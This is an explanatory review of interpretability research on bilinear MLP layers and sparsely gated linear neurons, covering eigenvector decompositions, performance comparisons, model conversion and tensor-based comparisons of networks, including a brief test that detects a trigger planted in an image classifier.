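*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, only a small fraction of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The two leading positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 matched its top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive but generally matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a clothing classifier, the leading eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

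The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starts had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1 per cent of the accuracy. They also found eigenvectors that mixed features. One for the digit 1 had 1s with different slopes in its positive and negative directions, which is possible because squaring ignores the sign.

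The clarity of the eigenvectors depended on how the network was trained. Without regularization (measures that discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data), the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost always blank. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like pen strokes. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors but hardly changed their appearance. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that noise also reduced this number, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase.

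The edge pixels illustrate how decomposing weights, unlike decomposing activations, can find patterns that never occur in the data. A large eigenvalue means only that the layer would respond strongly to a pattern if it appeared. Such patterns can distract from what the network normally does, but they can also reveal weaknesses. Pearce and colleagues used the weights to build a faint pattern confined to pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images. Adding it to images made the unregularized network misclassify many of them as the digit they had chosen. Shuffling the pattern's pixels made the effect much weaker, so the eigenvectors describe something the network uses.

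Pearce and colleagues also tried a task whose answer they knew. A classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the picture. Earlier researchers had needed the training data, a hint and several methods to work this out from an ordinary network. However, the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative. Pearce and colleagues also had to train a new bilinear network, since their method doesn't work on the original one.

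### Negation in a language model

The middle layers of a language model have no class scores to supply the output direction u, so Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the inputs and outputs of bilinear layers. The decomposition is exact for any given direction, but the choice of directions again depends on example data.

Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and promotes words like "good" and "safe". The weights showed strong interactions between input features for negation and input features for bad things, while neither kind had much effect on its own. The matrix Q had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. We would expect nearly equal and opposite eigenvalues from a product like x₁x₂, here of negation and sentiment.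 When the feature was active, the terms for these two eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with its strength.

The dictionary also contained a feature that promotes words like "bad" after a negation, and it pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.975). A one-sided dictionary can't show whether these are two unrelated features or opposite ends of one axis, but the weights give some evidence for a single axis. Both large eigenvectors involve negation and sentiment, and reversing the sentiment reverses the output. If the features were unrelated, we would expect the positive eigenvectors to involve one topic and the negative ones another.

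Pearce and colleagues then tested many features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. Approximations using only the largest eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's strength, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56 per cent of the variance in a feature's strength, so two eigenvectors often capture the main pattern but leave much unexplained.

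The result also depends on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five larger dictionaries on the same layer for different lengths of time. Sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two eigenvectors may therefore describe a feature badly because the layer's computation is complicated, or because the dictionary hasn't found the right direction.

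Even with a small dictionary of 2,048 input features, each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairwise interactions, counting each input feature's interaction with itself. When 30 features are active on a token, 465 of those interactions matter. Sharkey hoped to avoid listing every feature, but this way of using bilinear layers still starts from such a list.

### The performance cost

The table compares the prediction loss (lower is better) of bilinear layers with that of gated layers that use ReLU or SiLU on the gate. Abohwo and Mosen trained the networks in the last two rows for *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025).

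| Test | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, equal data (Pearce et al.) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Children's stories, equal training time (Pearce et al.) | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Children's stories, smaller model (Abohwo and Mosen) | 1.907 | 1.902 | 1.904 |
| Photographs of clothing (Abohwo and Mosen) | 0.567 | 0.532 | 0.361 |

In language models, the differences in performance are small. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 per cent less data, but each of its training steps took longer, which cancelled the advantage. An earlier comparison by Shazeer (2020), which Sharkey cites, found that bilinear layers also did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers in models with about 120 million parameters. The gap was clearer in the clothing classifier, where bilinear layers reached 84.6 per cent accuracy and SwiGLU reached 86.8 per cent.

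*Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (Riggs, 2026) extended the comparison to models with about 500 million parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed about the same amount of training to reach a given loss. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, so it is unknown whether bilinear layers would need more training than SwiGLU layers at the scale of leading models.

Abohwo and Mosen tried to remove the cost by putting a function back on the gate. Leaving out a small correction, it is

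x / (1 + |x|/2)

On the clothing photographs, this reduced the loss to 0.389. They then computed eigenvectors as if the gate were linear, and the most important ones had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of bilinear networks. But the eigenvectors no longer give the layer's exact output, because raising the gate's pre-activation from 1 to 4 only doubles the gate's value, whereas a linear gate would quadruple it. The similarity shows that the two kinds of network learned similar weights, but it doesn't measure how well the squares predict the new network's output.

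### Converting an existing model

Researchers can also turn a gated model into a bilinear one after training. SwiGLU's gate has the form x · sigmoid(βx), which is SiLU when β = 1 and the linear function x/2 when β = 0. Pearce and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept its SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used 400 million tokens in total, compared with 3 trillion for the original training. In the earlier experiment by Pearce and colleagues, setting β to 0 at once worked as well as lowering it gradually.

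The converted model may not use the same features as the original. At a pre-activation of −5, SiLU outputs −0.03, but x/2 outputs −2.5. Neurons whose gates were nearly closed therefore make large contributions after the switch, and the further training has to compensate. Pearce and colleagues compared only the losses. A researcher who wants to use the converted model to explain the original would first have to show that the two compute their answers in similar ways.

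### Stacks of bilinear layers

Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four input values, and three layers produce products of eight. Pearce and colleagues decomposed a two-layer digit classifier by working backwards, computing the second layer's eigenvectors for each digit and then using each one as an output direction for the first layer. With d dimensions and n layers, this gives up to dⁿ eigenvectors per digit. For six layers of width 512, that would be about 18 quadrillion, not counting attention.

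Some questions about a deep network don't require the full list. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate the cosine similarity between the tensors of two whole networks. They do this without writing out the full tensors, using a layer-by-layer method that Dooms and colleagues developed in 2025. Weight differences that don't affect the output don't change the score, which is 1 only if the networks compute the same function apart from a positive scale.

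One test used a bilinear classifier of house-number digits, with a second phase of training that added a hidden trigger. After this phase, a small black diamond in the corner made the network answer "9" 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 81 per cent. The test compared saved copies of the network from both phases. The table gives the average similarity between copies from the same phase minus the average similarity between copies from different phases.

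| What the measure compares | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors, for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The tensors showed the change more clearly than normal images did, and they showed which digit was affected. Comparing outputs worked better still, but it required already knowing the trigger. The tensor method needs a clean earlier copy for comparison, and it doesn't identify the trigger or the neurons responsible. Its score is equivalent to comparing outputs on normally distributed random inputs, so it counts differences on inputs that would never occur in practice.

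These results concern whole functions rather than features. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same mathematics to existing models, using bilinear layers to decompose their activations, so the network under study doesn't have to be bilinear.

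### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A bilinear layer uses all its neurons on every input. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) describes a layer called sgatlin, which has a very large pool of neurons but uses only a few at a time. It builds on the mixture of experts, a design in which a small network selects which parts of a layer to run. Each part, called an expert, is usually a large block of neurons, but in sgatlin it is a single neuron with no activation function.

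For an input z, the layer works as follows:

1. It compresses z to 128 numbers, called the query.
2. From the query it computes two lists of scores. Each neuron in the pool has a place in both lists, and its own score is the sum of the two entries. Two lists of 100 scores are therefore enough for 10,000 neurons.
3. It selects the eight neurons with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
4. Each selected neuron reads z along its input direction, multiplies the result by its score, and adds that multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.

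The layer runs sixteen such pools, or channels, in parallel and adds their results. With 10,000 neurons in each, the layer has 160,000 neurons and uses 128 of them, or 0.08 per cent, on each token.

Schug compared sgatlin with ordinary GELU layers, SwiGLU and two other mixtures of experts at four training budgets, giving every model at a given budget the same number of arithmetic operations. The largest models had about 4 billion parameters. At every budget, sgatlin predicted text competitively, and the designs with more parameters per operation generally did better. Adding an activation function to sgatlin's neurons made its predictions worse. The next table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of models with 1.2 billion parameters.

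| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| sgatlin | 18.19 |
| with SiLU | 20.64 |
| with GELU | 20.84 |
| with ReLU | 21.09 |

A perplexity of 21.09 corresponds to a loss about 0.15 higher than a perplexity of 18.19, a much larger gap than any between the gated language models above. This is possibly because ReLU would set every selected neuron with a negative value to zero, leaving fewer than 128 active.

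For the same number of operations, a sparse model needs far more memory for its parameters than a dense one, and current chips are much better at large dense multiplications than at fetching a few scattered neurons. Schug acknowledges that the results don't translate directly into training time. Bilinear layers, by contrast, matched their baseline for a given training time but did slightly worse for a given amount of data.

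### Where the nonlinearity went

Schug describes the layer as linear once its gating weights, meaning the scores of the selected neurons, are fixed. This is correct, but the scores change with every input. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of z, so it can be written as k · z for some vector k that depends on the neuron. A selected neuron therefore adds

(k · z)(w_in · z) w_out

which is a bilinear neuron. As long as the selection stays the same, doubling z quadruples the layer's output.

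The layer's nonlinearity thus comes from both selecting neurons and multiplying by their scores. Schug concludes from the comparison of activation functions that selection alone is enough to make the layer usefully nonlinear. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because every version also multiplied by the scores. Giving all selected neurons a fixed weight of 1 would isolate it.

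For any fixed selection of neurons, we can decompose the layer by building the matrix Q from the 128 active neurons and computing its eigenvectors, exactly as for a bilinear layer. This decomposition holds only for inputs for which the same neurons are active, and a large pool allows a very large number of selections.

Selecting the eight highest scores out of 10,000 does remove one ambiguity of gated neurons. Those scores will almost always be positive, so the sign of a neuron's activation depends only on its linear reading. A neuron should hardly ever promote a token through two negative values, as the one that promoted "again" did.

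### Similar tokens, similar neurons

Schug examined a small four-layer sgatlin model, also trained on children's stories. Each token has a long list of gating weights, a few of them non-zero, that determines which linear map the layer applies. Schug treats tokens with similar gating weights as using similar circuits.

On a two-dimensional map of the second layer's gating weights, punctuation marks formed clusters, as did forms of the verb "to be". Characters' names lay close together, near the pronouns. Schug then searched the third layer for the closest matches to individual tokens. The matches for "dog" included "cat", "kitten" and "bunny", and those for "Max" were mostly other names. Even the closest matches for "wore" were far away and had no clear connection to it.

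Some of this structure would probably appear with untrained gates too. The scores are linear in z, so two tokens with similar vectors get similar scores almost regardless of how the gating weights were trained. Comparing the clusters with those in the residual stream, or with those from a random gating network, would show how much the trained gates add, but Schug reports neither comparison. Some neurons are also more likely to be active together because they share entries in the two lists, regardless of meaning.

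To test whether the gating weights affect predictions, Schug used simple facts from the stories, such as that the turtle was slow. While the model read "The turtle was", Schug replaced its gating weights with those from a sentence about another noun and measured how far the model's preference moved from the original adjective towards the other noun's adjective. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the preference matches the one for the other sentence. For example, if the preference is 4 for the original sentence and −4 for the other, a change from 4 to 1.6 scores 0.3.

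The effects were moderate. They were larger when Schug replaced the weights at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. Replacing the weights in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, and replacing them in all four at once had a much larger effect.

Replacing the gating weights may transfer information about the other noun as well as change which neurons are selected, because each layer's replacement brings in 128 gating weights computed from that noun. Schug interprets the replacement as changing the circuit but not the data that flow through it. Replacing only the selection, and recomputing the gating weights from the original sentence, would separate the effect of selecting different neurons from the effect of any transferred information.

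### What each design makes readable

| | Bilinear layer | sgatlin |
|---|---|---|
| Readable from the weights alone | how any two input directions affect a chosen output direction | what each neuron reads and writes, and what raises its score |
| Requires example inputs | finding meaningful output directions in deep models | finding which neurons work together |
| Active neurons per token | all | 128 in the language models tested |
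| Main evidence so far | eigenvectors of image classifiers, one language circuit, correlations for many features | clusters and one test of factual recall in a small model |

Neither design guarantees that a neuron or an eigenvector represents one feature. With sgatlin, researchers have few active neurons to inspect, but Schug didn't rate how interpretable individual neurons were. The obvious next step would be to run the test Elhage and colleagues used for SoLU, with examples from the whole range of activity.

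Normalization is less of an obstacle within a single layer than it might seem. Suppose a normalization step divides the input by its root mean square, r, before a bilinear layer without constants. The output along u becomes

(λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …) / r²

Every term shrinks by the same factor, so the relative importance of the eigenvectors doesn't change. In sgatlin, dividing z by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so the layer selects the same neurons. But after the layer adds its output to the residual stream, the next normalization divides by a number that depends on everything in the stream. This causes difficulty because it couples features that the layers treat separately. Riggs writes that this kind of normalization can also be expressed with tensors, but gives no details.

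Attention is harder to handle, but Sharkey showed how to write out a one-layer transformer with a bilinear layer if we hold the attention patterns fixed. Each of a neuron's two readings receives contributions from the token itself and from every attention head. With 12 heads, multiplying the two readings gives 13 × 13 = 169 combinations, each with its own readable weights. Pearce and colleagues used such combinations to find what a small model relies on to predict quotation marks. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights connected a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

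The model computes its attention patterns from the input with softmax, so they aren't really fixed. If we fix them for one input, along with the normalization and any gates, even an ordinary transformer becomes a linear map. *TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) uses this to describe standard transformers without changing their design. But the map is different for every input, so it doesn't provide the general description that decomposing weights is meant to provide.

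The alternative is to replace softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, as Riggs did, so that nearly the whole transformer consists of sums and products. A transformer with this attention and bilinear layers needed about 4 per cent more training data than the standard design to reach the same loss, and about 10 per cent more parameters. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. In smaller models, the new attention did much worse, perhaps because the training settings suited softmax.

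Replacing softmax makes the mathematics uniform, but the expressions still become very large. According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, this form of attention produces products of five input values. A bilinear layer doubles that to ten, and each further block multiplies the number by ten, so a transformer with 12 blocks would contain products of up to a trillion values. Their largest demonstration was a language model with two of these attention layers and no bilinear MLP layers.
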